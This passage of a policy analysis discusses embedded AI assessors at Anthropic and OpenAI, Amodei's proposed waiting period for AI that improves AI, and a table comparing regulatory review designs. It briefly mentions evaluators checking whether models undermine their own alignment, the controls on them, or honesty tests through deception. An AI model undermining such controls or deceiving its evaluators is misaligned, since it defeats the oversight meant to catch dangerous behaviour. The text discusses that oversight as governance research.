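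For METR's first assessment under this arrangement, its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. They took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern in a race. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, whereas a regulator with a legal duty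 of confidentiality could ask to see all of it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its access, which helps keep readers from overestimating how thorough the assessment was.

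The smallest of these projects may be the most relevant to fast lanes because it examines a developer's testing as well as its models, and cut corners would show up in the testing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they capture deception and manipulation.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers found OpenAI's safety programme far short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up the programme.

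Neither company gets a place in a regulator's queue for taking part, so these agreements don't yet show how assessors would affect a race for a place. A regulator could offer a shorter final review to developers whose assessors had been present since testing began. The assessors would already have done some of the checking, so the shorter review wouldn't reduce scrutiny by the same amount. A company could respond by keeping its riskiest work outside the agreed scope, or by letting assessors know that awkward findings might end the arrangement. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with a different problem, that some assessors may hope for a job at the company.

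The supply of assessors is perhaps the tightest limit. METR is already working with both companies. If only the largest developers can attract a credible team of assessors, a fast lane that requires one will mostly benefit those developers.

### A minimum wait instead of a head start

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes almost the opposite of a fast lane. One of its five principles for US legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. As Lifland quotes the proposal, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could make this period much longer.

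When every company has to wait, none can get ahead by skipping the wait. A company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own.

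A minimum interval between training and filing, however, doesn't ensure that a developer tests its model. The developer could leave the model idle and still comply, whereas a completeness gate depends on what the developer has done. A three-month minimum would also change nothing in the basic worked example, because even the hurried developer there tests for 4.8 months. Amodei's proposed wait is meant to address a different danger, that AI research could speed up beyond human control, and it would work alongside compulsory risk assessments and outside audits.

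Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect the companies asking for it. VandeHei and Allen quote the argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs while the makers of many small custom models can't. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory audits, which cost roughly the same whether a model earns $1 million or $1 billion. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models and would delay release rather than require more compliance staff. An equal wait might still protect the leader by making it harder for a close rival to overtake. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, so exempting all small models would carry its own risk.

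Delay also hurts users. Amodei's essay opens with the hope of better treatments for disease, and a rule that slows the next model also slows the discoveries it would make possible. The proposal limits this harm because it restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones. Doctors and scientists could still use the new model during the wait, provided the company was allowed to release it.

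In a model by Lifland's group, if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. These are medians from very wide ranges. Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout, would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, while the six-week training delay would add only two or three days. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low, but the comparison still shows that where a pause falls can matter more than how long it lasts.

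Others object that the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. Häggström optimistically assumes six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, which would make the waits add up to 12 weeks. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research followed by an attempt at an international deal, because the slowdown Lifland thinks necessary would last years, much longer than the US lead over China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

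Developers could also weaken a waiting period by improving their models in many small steps, so that none is "significantly" more capable than the last. They might call a project safety research even if it also improves capabilities. An agency would have to settle such cases quickly, which would require much the same scarce experts as a fast lane does.

### The designs side by side

The risks in the table come from the worked example, where a first-come slot gave a 12 percent chance of a defect. For forfeiture and second reviews, the risk is the 10 percent chance that a defect gets past a reviewer who initially catches half of defects.

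| Design | What it changes | Where it exists | How companies or officials could game it | Main cost | Risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness gate | Sets a minimum of testing | Grid connection; FDA filing checks | Weak studies that satisfy a checklist | Checking before review begins | 5.4% if the standard takes eight months |
| Recurring batch windows, with ties or a lottery | Removes the gain from filing sooner | Grid connection; shared first place for generics | Duplicate entries | Waiting for the next window | 8% on average |
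| Slots for all who qualify | Removes the limit on places | Priority review vouchers; breakthrough devices | Splitting or relabelling products | Enough reviewers for busy periods | 8% |
| Ranking by evidence | Rewards more testing | Grid scoring, though not for safety | Easy tests and selective reporting | Later launches; disputed scores | 4% |
| Loss of the slot | Raises the cost of failing review | Forfeiture for generic drugs | Avoiding or hiding tests | Inspections and appeals | 9.4% |
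| More reviewers | Shrinks the value of a slot | FedRAMP's cleared backlog | Filing early and relying on reviewers | Salaries and scarce experts | 9% if the slot saves one month |
| Second review of rushed approvals | Catches more defects | Proposed for drugs | Moving approval dates | A second team; delay | 7.5% |
| Stronger liability or insurance | Raises the cost of defects | EU product liability rules | Thinly funded subsidiaries | Premiums and slow lawsuits | 8% if a defect costs half as much again |
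| Embedded assessors | Exposes missing tests | Anthropic and OpenAI pilots | Narrow scope; redactions | Scarce assessors | Not estimated |
| Minimum interval | Removes the gain from moving on quickly | Proposed by Amodei; 14-day trial at Anthropic | Small steps; idle waiting | Delayed benefits | 12%, since three months doesn't bind |
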